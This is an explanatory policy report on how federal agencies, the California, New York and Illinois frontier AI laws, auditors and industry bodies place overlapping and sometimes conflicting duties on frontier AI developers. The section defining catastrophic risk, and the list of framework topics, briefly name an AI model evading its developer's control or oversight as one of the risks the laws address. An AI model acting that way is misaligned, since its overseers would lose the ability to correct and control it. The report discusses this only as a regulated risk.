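# Overlapping and conflicting obligations on frontier AI developers: federal, state, audit and industry rules on one company

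## Who can impose obligations on one frontier AI developer?

A frontier AI developer builds artificial intelligence models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. No single regulator oversees these companies in the United States. Federal departments, states, outside auditors and industry groups all make demands on them, under different laws and sometimes under no law.

The most precise definition comes from statutes enacted in California, New York and Illinois. All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later training that refines an existing model. A company that has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties. The computing threshold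 doesn't measure ability, so a model that reached the same abilities with fewer operations would fall outside these laws.

Few companies qualify as frontier developers. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote that "only a handful" of models were above the threshold in July 2026, and gave projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) have agreements with the federal government to test their models. That list gives a fair idea of which companies qualify, although the legal definition doesn't depend on these agreements.

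The demands on these companies differ in force. Binding law applies whether or not the company agrees, and a court can enforce it. A contract binds only those who signed it, and a company that breaks one risks paying damages or losing the other party's business. A voluntary commitment carries no legal penalty of its own. Twenty leading companies made commitments of this kind when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in connection with the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Informal pressure may leave no written record. An official makes the government's wishes known, and the company works out what might happen if it declines. One authority can use several of these kinds of demand at once.

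### Federal agencies

The clearest case is the Department of Commerce, whose Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses, mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The bureau can require a company to get a licence before it sends a controlled item abroad or shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States. It often does this by public rule, but it can also tell one company privately, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence.

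In June 2026 Commerce sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both. The government published neither the letter nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identified the 2018 Act as the most likely authority and called the breadth of the order unprecedented, since Commerce had mostly used such letters for chip exports to particular buyers in China. Commerce threatened Anthropic with criminal charges in the letter, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026), and the Act allows prison terms of up to 20 years for wilful violations. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5,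 Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

The Commerce Department also tests models by agreement, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of its standards institute, NIST. Government evaluators examine models before and after release, sometimes in classified settings. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that the evaluators can see what the model is capable of. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models that remained unreleased. The stated aim is "voluntary product improvements". CAISI cannot fine a developer or block a release, and participation is formally voluntary. But the Secretary of Commerce, who directs CAISI, also issued the June order to Anthropic, so a developer considering whether to decline testing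 has to take both of the department's roles into account.

Security agencies have a newer role in a voluntary scheme under Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and cybersecurity, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. An executive order instructs federal agencies and does not by itself create duties for private companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the National Security Agency leads the design of a classified test that determines which models the scheme covers, and the Treasury leads on a framework under which companies disclose their models. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Department of Defense contribute to both. Developers who take part give the government up to 30 days with a new model before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not require licensing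 or clearance, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline. CISA's binding directives apply only to civilian federal agencies.

The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) questions how voluntary this arrangement is in practice, arguing that developers know they could face legal and financial backlash if they release a model without the government's approval. It cites the June order as part of its evidence. The executive order had given Commerce only a consultative role in designing the classified tests, but ten days later Commerce restricted two models before any such test existed.

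The rest of the evidence comes from the Department of Defense, which deals with developers mainly as a customer, through contracts. Anthropic's terms restricted using its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. When Anthropic refused to drop those restrictions in February 2026, the department designated it a "supply chain risk", a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work. A federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. Courts can therefore check this kind of pressure, but only after the government has applied it. Both episodes involve Anthropic, so they are weak evidence of how the government would treat other developers.

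The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has authority over frontier developers because it has authority over nearly every large business. It enforces the ban on unfair or deceptive commercial practices in Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. It can demand documents, written answers and testimony, and can ask a federal court to compel a company that refuses. At the end of a case, it can obtain an order that governs the company's conduct for years, with fines for each breach. The FTC can do all this without an AI statute. For example, it can charge a developer that advertises a safeguard it does not have with deception, as it could any firm that makes false claims about a product.

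The Securities and Exchange Commission protects investors. The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company that offers shares to the public to disclose the facts that matter to a buyer, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires it to keep reporting afterwards. The commission can halt an offering, sue for penalties and ask a court to bar executives from running public companies. Its rules against fraud also cover private sales of shares, so they apply to developers that have never listed on an exchange. The commission judges whether a company told investors the truth about risks that could affect the value of their shares, not whether its models are safe. For a frontier developer, those risks can include a serious accident or a government order to withdraw a product.

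### State legislatures, agencies and attorneys general

States can regulate without permission from Congress because they have a general power to protect the health, safety and welfare of their residents. Kohler (2025), in *Technology Federalism*, calls them "regulators of first resort" for technologies on which Congress has been slow to legislate. Crowell & Moring reads all three state frontier AI laws as covering any developer whose models people in the state can use, wherever the developer is based, which includes practically every major developer in the world.

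The legislatures gave the daily work to quite different existing departments. The table draws on the statutory texts: AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy in a public archive of AI laws; the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026); and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois penalties are those in the bill as the state Senate passed it.

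| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed September 2025 | Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, final version signed March 2026 | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), signed July 2026 |
| Department that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
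| Who sues over violations | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Penalty for failing to register | No registration duty | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |

These laws are binding, but their fines are modest. For a company just over the revenue line, a $1 million fine is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and failing to register in New York for a year would cost $365,000 in daily penalties. The Commerce letter, by contrast, took two products off the market at once. New York's office can also write rules, a power that could matter more over time. It may consider further reporting and publication requirements, so a developer's duties can grow without another vote of the legislature. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for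 Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, singles out this authority in its summary of the Act.

Each state also has its own consumer protection law, usually similar to the one the FTC enforces. The state's attorney general can investigate and sue under that law even if the state has passed nothing on frontier AI. Private citizens can sue for harm under tort law, the state rules on compensation for injury, and Kohler notes that developers must consider that risk whatever regulators do. Each frontier AI law contains a clause making its duties add to a developer's duties under other laws, so a developer cannot defend itself in one state merely by showing that it complied with another state's law.

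### Auditors, industry bodies and standards

Private bodies cannot punish a developer on their own authority, but a statute or a contract can give them some power over it. Illinois has done this for auditors. From January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with the Act's rules on risk management and disclosure. The auditor cannot fine anyone or stop a release, but the Act entitles it to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents that the public sees only in part. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state agency and the attorney general. A developer that denies the auditor access will struggle to produce the required audit, and the attorney general can sue if the audit is missing.

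The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes recommended safety practices and helps its members share information about threats. It can ask members to do only what they have agreed to, and a company that objects can leave. Standards organisations similarly publish guidance that a company may ignore unless a law or contract requires it to comply. Examples are the International Organization for Standardization's standard for managing AI systems (ISO/IEC 42001) and NIST's risk management framework.

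State law can make such documents binding. All three statutes require a large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The developer must then follow its published framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not. If the Forum recommends a certain test for dangerous biological knowledge and a developer writes that test into its framework, skipping the test would breach state law, even though legislators never voted to require it.

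The developer decides which practices to adopt in its framework and how to word them, and it can change the framework later if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. This gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. A vague framework still carries some legal risk, because the same statutes forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

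Frameworks began as voluntary documents. In SB 53, California's legislature found that the major developers had already made them an industry practice, but that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently. The law requires large developers to publish them.

### How federal and state power divide

The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can displace, or preempt, state rules. It can do so expressly in a statute. Courts also infer preemption where a company could not obey both laws, where a state law would obstruct the purpose of a federal one, or where Congress has regulated a field so fully that it leaves no room for state law. A federal agency can preempt state law by regulation, but only within the authority Congress has given it. Where Congress has not acted, states may legislate, subject to constitutional limits such as the rule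 against undue burdens on interstate commerce.

An executive order alone cannot preempt a state statute, so a developer has to obey a state law until a court or Congress overrides it. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. That December the president signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, to consider a national reporting standard that would override state rules. Crowell & Moring doubts that such a standard would survive a legal challenge unless Congress clearly authorized it. Litigation is slower but has a firmer legal basis, and the law firm Pillsbury notes that the Justice Department has joined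 xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, which would be true even if the Act did not say so. More unusually, it also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. Read literally, this would let a federal customer release a developer from a Californian duty through a purchase contract, without a vote in Congress. The Act also overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

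Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI, so individual states have written their own, while federal agencies have used powers that older statutes gave them for other purposes.

The European Union's AI Act also binds these companies when they offer their models in Europe, wherever they are headquartered. Its computing threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and regulators can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. CSIS concludes that the European regime covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any US state law. Its penalties are also larger. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

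## When does overlap become incoherence?

Most regulated companies face overlapping rules and can usually obey them all by doing extra work. The overlap is serious when extra work isn't enough to comply with every rule. The four terms below, each with a simplified example, distinguish these situations.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Two authorities require the same act, so one act, filed twice, satisfies both | Two states require a developer to publish its frontier AI framework, and the same document meets both laws |
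| Divergence | Two authorities require different acts that one company can still perform together, at a cost | One state requires a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and another requires a test of its hacking ability |
| Direct conflict | Obeying one authority means disobeying another | A state law requires a developer to publish a test result that a federal order tells it to keep secret |
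| Operational incoherence | The company has no workable course of action that meets all its obligations in the time allowed, or cannot tell whether it has one | Three regulators want separate reports from a small security team that is still trying to contain the theft of a model |

To define these terms exactly, let Pᵢ be the set of all courses of action that would satisfy obligation i, and let F be the set of courses the company can carry out in the time allowed. The n obligations are coherent if at least one course in F satisfies them all, that is, if P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ ∩ F is not empty. Two rules duplicate each other if their sets are identical, diverge if their sets differ but share a course in F, and conflict directly if their sets have no course in common.

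Every direct conflict produces operational incoherence, but rules that are compatible on paper can produce it too. Suppose three incident reports are due in the same week, each takes 40 hours, and the only people able to write them have 100 hours between them. They could finish any two of the reports, but all three would take 120 hours. A lawyer who compared the rules two at a time would find no problem. Hiring more people in advance would solve this problem, but it would not resolve a direct conflict.

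A company may also have a lawful course of action and not know it. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) write that firms are unsure which AI standards and frameworks to follow, and that firms working across borders may not know whether sub-national rules apply to them. The paper, which Google's charitable arm funded, states this as a premise and does not measure how many firms are affected.

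The set F has to exclude the option of quitting the market. A company that never trains or releases a frontier model satisfies nearly every rule about frontier models, so if quitting counted as compliance, almost any collection of rules would be coherent.

### When following the strictest rule works

Companies often deal with differing rules by following the strictest one everywhere. This works when the rules differ only in degree. For example, New York's law gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and California's gives 15 days. If both periods start at the same time, a developer that meets New York's deadline also meets California's. The same applies to any number of deadlines that start together, since a developer that meets the earliest also meets the rest.

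The method fails when one rule requires what another forbids. Suppose a federal investigator orders the same developer to tell nobody for ten days, to avoid alerting the thief. Then t must be at most 72 and at least 240, which is impossible. Neither rule is stricter overall, because New York's rule limits delay and the investigator's order limits disclosure. Reporting at the midpoint, after 156 hours, would break both.

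Whether a duty to publish conflicts with a duty to keep secret depends on exactly what each one covers. If a state law lets a developer remove sensitive passages from a document before publishing it, and a secrecy order covers only those passages, the developer can obey both. But the developer can't obey both if the law requires it to publish a fact that the order protects.

### When a rule may be invalid

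A developer may have to act on a rule that no court has yet upheld or struck down. Suppose a state law requires it to publish a safety document and a federal order forbids publication. If the order is valid and has the force of federal law, it overrides the state law and the developer must withhold the document. Otherwise, the state duty stands and the developer must publish. Only one course is lawful, but the developer doesn't know which, and the deadline may come before a court rules.

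In that position, the size of the penalties can matter more than the legal merits. If p is the probability that the order is valid, the expected cost of publishing is p times the federal penalty, and the expected cost of withholding is (1 − p) times the state penalty. Suppose that defying the federal order would cost $100 million in fines and lost sales, and that the state penalty is the maximum of $1 million for a first violation. Publishing then has the lower expected cost only if p is below 1/101, or about 1 percent. A company that cared only about money would obey the order even if its lawyers were 98 percent sure it was unlawful.

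The $100 million figure is hypothetical, but Commerce's June 2026 order to Anthropic suggests that the imbalance is realistic. A developer can ask a court to suspend a rule that may be unconstitutional while the challenge proceeds, but this helps only if the court acts before the deadline.

### The courts' test of impossibility

Courts set aside a state rule when a company cannot obey both that rule and federal law, but they read "cannot" narrowly. The standard example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers, Inc. v. Paul* (1963). California banned the sale of avocados containing less than 8 percent oil, to keep unripe fruit out of shops. Federal rules for Florida growers based ripeness on picking date, size and weight, and California turned away some Florida avocados that met those rules. The growers argued that the federal standard displaced California's.

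The court disagreed. It held that a federal rule automatically displaces a state rule only where obeying both is a "physical impossibility", as it would be if federal rules banned avocados with more than 7 percent oil while California banned those with less than 8. Under the actual rules, growers could comply with both by leaving the fruit on the tree longer. The court treated the burden on interstate trade as a separate question and sent it back for a new trial. It also rejected the idea that a federal certificate protects its holder from stricter state rules. By the same reasoning, a developer would not be exempt from a stricter state requirement just because its model had passed federal testing.

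The U.S. Supreme Court's *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011) made impossibility somewhat easier to show. Two women who developed a severe neurological disorder after taking a generic digestive drug sued the manufacturers under state law for inadequate warnings. State law required a stronger label, but federal law required a generic drug's label to match the brand-name label. The manufacturers could have asked the Food and Drug Administration to help them get the brand-name label changed, but the majority considered this irrelevant. It held that the question was whether a company could "independently" do what state law required, and that a company that needs an agency's special permission and help cannot. A close parallel would be a state law requiring an AI developer to publish something it may release only with a federal agency's consent.

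Two years later, in *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co. v. Bartlett*, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to count withdrawing a product as a way of obeying both laws, and the definition of F needs the same exclusion.

Most practical incoherence would still not meet the impossibility test. If a team had 100 hours for 120 hours of work, the court would not treat the staff shortage as legal impossibility. The test also compares only state law with federal law, so it does not cover conflicts between two states, between two federal agencies, or between an auditor's contract and a statute. When a court does find impossibility, it sets the state rule aside, so the conflicts a company must keep managing are those that do not meet the test.

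### Why governments share authority

Legal scholars have mostly studied overlap from the government's side. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, observe that Congress often gives several agencies similar functions, or divides one problem among them, in fields from border security to food safety. They call this "shared regulatory space" rather than "redundancy" because the latter suggests literal duplication. In their account, such arrangements are so persistent that merging agencies won't remove the difficulty. Shared authority can draw on each agency's specialist knowledge, but that benefit is lost if the agencies work at cross-purposes.

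Freeman and Rossi build on a small literature. Jacob Gersen wrote in 2006 about "overlapping and underlapping" jurisdiction, where underlap means a gap that no agency covers. Legislators who try hard to eliminate overlap therefore risk creating gaps. Gersen (2014), in *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street*, examined the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law that Congress passed after the 2008 crisis. He distinguished "either-or enforcement", where either of two agencies can bring a case against a company, from "mother-may-I" arrangements, where one agency has to go through another before it acts. Under the second, a company may have to wait for both agencies to agree.

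Jason Marisam studied "duplicative delegations", in which Congress gives the same power to more than one agency. Legislators often do this by accident, in statutes written years apart. Marisam argued that agencies would cause a great deal of disruption if they all used the same power at once, and that "antiduplication institutions" keep them from doing so.

Such institutions work best where somebody has authority over all the regulators. Freeman and Rossi think the president is well placed to impose coordination on federal agencies, including to some extent the independent ones. Nobody has similar authority over the Commerce Department, California's attorney general and a private auditor together, so Freeman and Rossi's remedies suit a frontier developer's federal obligations better than its full set of obligations.

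The main argument for keeping some overlap is that a second regulator may catch what the first one misses. If each regulator misses one violation in five, and their mistakes are independent, both miss only one violation in 25. A second regulator can also act when the first is unwilling to, perhaps because the industry has won it over or because a new administration has other priorities.

But independence is a strong assumption. Two state offices that read the same framework from the same developer may well miss the same omission, and then the second office adds little. Shared responsibility can also make each regulator less careful, since each may expect the other to act and neither takes the whole blame for a failure. If each regulator's miss rate rises from one in five to one in two, the pair misses a quarter of violations, more than one careful regulator would miss alone. The break-even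 point is a miss rate of about 45 percent each. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for frontier AI.

In *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, Doran (2011) suggests a way to keep part of the benefit of overlap. The committee system in Congress encourages lawmakers to create overlapping programmes, and Doran finds that this redundancy brings useful information but has distributive costs. He favours reforms that allow redundancy in designing programmes but discourage it in carrying them out. For frontier AI, that would mean letting several bodies propose safety tests and having one of them run the tests.

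### How often real rules conflict

The best measurement of overlapping requirements comes from computer security. Four federal agencies each set security rules that states must follow to receive their sensitive data: the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the FBI, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the Social Security Administration (SSA). *Cybersecurity* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared these rules using 616 security controls from a NIST catalogue. GAO also surveyed chief information security officers across 55 states, territories and the District of Columbia, and 50 replied.

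GAO recorded a "conflicting parameter" whenever an agency set a specific value, such as a time limit, that differed from another agency's. By this measure, 49 percent of CMS's requirements conflicted, as did 60 percent of the IRS's, 61 percent of the FBI's and 79 percent of SSA's. In total, 390 of the 680 requirements in the four policies conflicted. Another 86 appeared in only one agency's policy.

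These percentages need careful reading because the auditors deliberately chose controls for which each agency sets its own value, and those are the controls most likely to differ. In addition, many of the "conflicts" are differences of degree. The last column of the table, which is not part of GAO's analysis, gives a practice that appears to satisfy all four agencies if the retention periods are treated as minimums.

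| Requirement | CMS | FBI | IRS | SSA | Practice that fits all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep audit records | 10 years | 1 year | 7 years | 3 years, preferably 7 | 10 years |
| Assess security controls | Every year | Every 3 years | Every year | No set interval | Every year |
| Train users in security | Every year | Within 6 months of assignment, then every 2 years | Every year | Every year | Within 6 months, then every year |
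| Lock an account after failed logins | 3 within 15 minutes | No more than 5 | No more than 3 within 120 minutes | At least 3 and no more than 5 | 3 within 120 minutes |

In the terms used here, all four rows show divergence. The login rule comes closest to a direct conflict, because SSA sets both a minimum and a maximum number of failed attempts before a lockout. If another agency had required a lockout after two failed attempts, following the strictest rule would have broken SSA's.

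Still, at least 34 of the 46 security officers who answered the question reported that the differing requirements caused moderate to very great increases in calendar time, staff hours and purchasing costs. Several federal agencies asked states for the same documents, and none of the four had a policy for coordinating its assessments with the others. The officers were describing their own burden and had some reason to emphasise it, and GAO accepted that an agency's particular legal duties or risks could justify some of the differences. The study nevertheless shows that rules can add work and expense even when it is possible to follow them all.

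In a Canadian analysis in *SCITUS*, Etemad (2026) extracted 127 requirements on AI systems from federal sources and four provinces, and sorted them by whether they repeated, complemented or contradicted one another. Only 23 overlapped, meaning that they imposed the same obligation in different jurisdictions. Etemad found two potential conflicts, and a company could resolve both by doing more. In one, federal rules pointed towards outside reviewers while Ontario emphasised internal governance, and an organisation can have both. Etemad concludes that the requirements are "predominantly additive".

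This fits the GAO evidence, but it is a weak guide to US law on frontier AI. The paper promotes a compliance framework from Etemad's own company, and the requirements mostly concern organisations that use AI, such as hospitals and employers. Ontario had not yet issued detailed regulations under its AI provisions. Etemad attributes the lack of major conflicts partly to the early stage of provincial regulation, so conflicts may appear as the rules become more specific.

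Etemad also describes four types of real conflict, which extra work alone does not remove:

- Public disclosure can expose information that an organisation has to protect for reasons of security or confidentiality.
- Testing a system for bias can require personal data, such as ethnicity, that privacy law restricts.
- Different mathematical definitions of fairness can be incompatible.
- Making a system fairer can make it less accurate.

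The third type arises because a system sometimes cannot satisfy two definitions of fairness at once. Suppose that 50 of 100 applicants in one group are qualified for a job, and 20 of 100 in another. A perfectly accurate system makes no errors in either group, but it selects 50 people from the first and 20 from the second. To equalise the selection rates, it must reject qualified people from the first group or accept unqualified people from the second. This becomes a legal conflict only if different authorities require different definitions, and Etemad notes that Canadian regulations do not specify which to use. The fourth type is a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, which becomes a conflict between rules only if the law sets minimum levels for both.

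Conflict between disclosure and security is the type that matters most for frontier developers, because the state laws rely on publication and the federal government is concerned with secrecy. Etemad proposes publishing a system's purpose and overall results while protecting the details that an attacker could use. That works as long as the authorities agree on which details to protect.

### What the "patchwork" costs

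Opponents of state AI laws often call them a patchwork and argue that complying with them is expensive. The International Center for Law & Economics' *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork* refers to "rapidly multiplying burdens" and calls for a federal moratorium on new state laws, but does not estimate what companies pay. It also says that overlapping rules impose contradictory demands, but gives no example of two rules that a company could not obey together. Most of its examples concern systems that make decisions about jobs, housing or loans, and one of them, a Virginia bill, never became law because the governor vetoed it.

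The think tank's only frontier AI example is an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, which still called for outside auditors. It warned that auditors would be scarce and slow. That concern now applies to the annual audits in the Illinois law.

In *The Growing Risks of Fragmented State AI Laws* (Center for Data Innovation), Lee argues for federal preemption on similar grounds, also without estimating costs. Lee contrasts an Illinois bill that would require companies to disclose their use of AI in commercial dealings with a Maine measure that requires disclosure only where a reasonable consumer could be misled, and concludes that businesses must tailor their notices state by state. But businesses could also satisfy both states by disclosing everywhere. Lee also cites a North Carolina bill on rent-setting algorithms, which have little to do with frontier developers.

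Etemad gives figures based on 15 Canadian organisations, ten of them public bodies. Handling each jurisdiction separately took 12 to 16 weeks and 192 to 256 hours of staff time per AI system, and outside advice cost $45,000 to $75,000 where an organisation lacked its own experts. The paper does not explain how it chose the organisations or collected the data. Both ends of the staff-time range equal exactly 16 hours a week, which suggests that the hours were calculated from an assumed rate rather than recorded. The paper's claim that a unified approach would cut the time to six to eight weeks is based on illustrative scenarios.

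None of the 15 was a frontier developer, so the figures give only a rough sense of scale. Ten times the highest figure for outside advice would be $750,000, or 0.15 percent of $500 million, the revenue at which a developer counts as large. Paperwork expenses of that size would be a minor burden for such a company. Delaying a release, or taking scarce security staff away from an incident to write reports, could cost it far more, but none of these publications estimates either cost.

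## How far do the California, New York and Illinois laws differ?

The three state laws on frontier AI are broadly similar. New York and Illinois modelled their laws on California's SB 53, and the three texts do not directly conflict. Nearly all the differences are duties that only one or two of the states impose.

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed in March 2026 addressed this by aligning the Act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed in July with a law that uses the same "core regulatory template", according to the firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

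The table compares the main duties of a large frontier developer.

| | California | New York | Illinois | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for the framework and audit | Divergence in timing |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same | Same | Duplication |
| Published framework | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same topics | As in California | Slight divergence |
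| Framework updates | Yearly review, with material changes published within 30 days | Same | Same | Duplication |
| Report on each new frontier model | By the time of deployment | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries | Divergence |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Same | Same | Duplication |
| Ownership filing | None | Every two years | Every year | Divergence |
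| Whistleblower duties | Yes | None | Yes | Divergence |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year | Divergence |

### Who and what the laws cover

All three laws concern the same narrow set of disasters. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

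- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois both specify that a fall in the value of shares is not property damage, so an incident whose only harm was a $2 billion fall in a company's market value would not qualify. Because the three states' definitions match, a developer can run one set of risk assessments for all of them.

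The differences in coverage are small. New York exempts academic research by accredited colleges and universities in the state, and Illinois has no such exemption. The two states also define "deploy" slightly differently, and deploying a model triggers the duty to publish a report on it. Neither state counts giving a model to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it as deployment, but Illinois also excludes giving it to them mainly to research it. A company that lends an unreleased model to a university laboratory for research might therefore have to publish a report in New York but not in Illinois. Publishing would satisfy both laws, but it would reveal the model earlier than the company wanted.

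A frontier developer that isn't large must still publish basic facts about each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the attorney general's civil penalties in New York and Illinois apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that published nothing would break the law without facing a fine under either Act's main penalty clause.

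### Can one framework satisfy all three?

A developer can use one framework document for both New York and Illinois, because the two laws list the same ten topics for it in almost the same words. The topics include the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the measures that reduce that risk, the security of unreleased model weights, the use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used inside the company might evade oversight.

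New York's wording is more demanding. California and Illinois require a framework to describe the developer's approach, and a promise to review safeguards before each release does that. New York requires a description "in detail", which might mean naming the officials who conduct the review and the criteria they apply. The New York Act doesn't define "in detail", so a cautious developer would write its framework to meet New York's requirement and publish the same document everywhere.

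This works because the laws prescribe topics and leave the developer to decide what to promise on each. John Bailey defends this approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The approach also keeps the laws compatible, because a single document would no longer be enough if each state required its own tests.

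A company that uses the same document in all three states could still be fined in each for the same broken promise, because none of the laws gives credit for a fine paid elsewhere. The fines could total up to $3 million if it were a first violation in each state. For a later violation, they could total up to $7 million, with $1 million in California and $3 million each in New York and Illinois. That would be 1.4 percent of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold. The three attorneys general would also decide separately whether to sue, so the company might settle with one and still face the others.

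### When the Illinois duties begin

Law firm summaries disagree on when Illinois's framework and transparency duties start. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* gives 1 January 2027 as the Act's effective date and a start date one year later for certain duties, including the audit. In the Act, the sentence creating the framework duty opens with "Beginning January 1, 2028". The provisions on transparency reports, internal-use summaries, false statements and whistleblowers have no later date, so they apply from 1 January 2027. The Act separately sets the same start date for the ownership filing.

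Throughout 2027, Illinois will require a large developer's transparency report to summarise the risk assessments made under the developer's framework, but it will not yet require the developer to have a framework. In practice, the developer will already have the framework that California requires. The Illinois Act defines a framework simply as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the Californian document fits that definition.

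It is less clear whether Illinois could fine a developer in 2027 for breaking the framework it published for California. The penalty clause, which has no start date, covers a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", but the duty to comply starts in 2028. A developer would have a good argument that it cannot violate the duty before then.

### Reports and filings

A transparency report accompanies each new or substantially modified frontier model. It gives the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer adds summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework.

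Only Illinois requires these summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims", but the Act does not define the format. This difference causes little difficulty, because any report that meets the Illinois rule also meets the other two. New York and Illinois let a developer put the required information in a larger document, such as the system card that companies already publish with a new model. In Illinois, however, that permission covers the paragraphs on what the report must contain, but not the separate paragraph on format. A company that publishes only a conventional system card could therefore include all the required content and still violate the Act.

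Developers send their summaries of risk from internal use to the state confidentially. ZwillGen (2025), another law firm, lists reporting catastrophic risk assessments to the state among California's main duties, and New York and Illinois copied this duty. Each state has its own receiving agency, so a company that prepares four summaries a year will make 12 filings. It can ask for a schedule other than every three months, but in New York the regulator has to agree.

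New York and Illinois require nearly identical ownership filings. Both ask for the company's names and addresses, three contacts and a list of major owners. A privately held developer lists everyone who holds a stake of 5 percent or more, or who held one in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the developer lists only owners of 50 percent or more. Many large public companies have no such owner, so their filings may reveal little about who controls them.

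The New York and Illinois filings differ mainly in timing. Unless ownership or other material facts change, a developer files every year in Illinois and every two years in New York. It could renew both every year with almost the same information. Each state also charges large developers for the cost of running its own law, and paying one state does not reduce the fee owed to the other. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California charges no such fee. Neither the New York Act nor the Illinois Act explains how to divide the cost. If an office cost $5 million a year and five companies shared it equally, each would pay $1 million, as much as the maximum fine for a first violation.

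### Whistleblowers

New York's legislators removed whistleblower protections from the final version of the RAISE Act. CSIS calls this a missed opportunity because the protections cost little and most of the other frameworks it studied include them. California and Illinois both require developers to tell employees about their rights, for example by posting notices at work.

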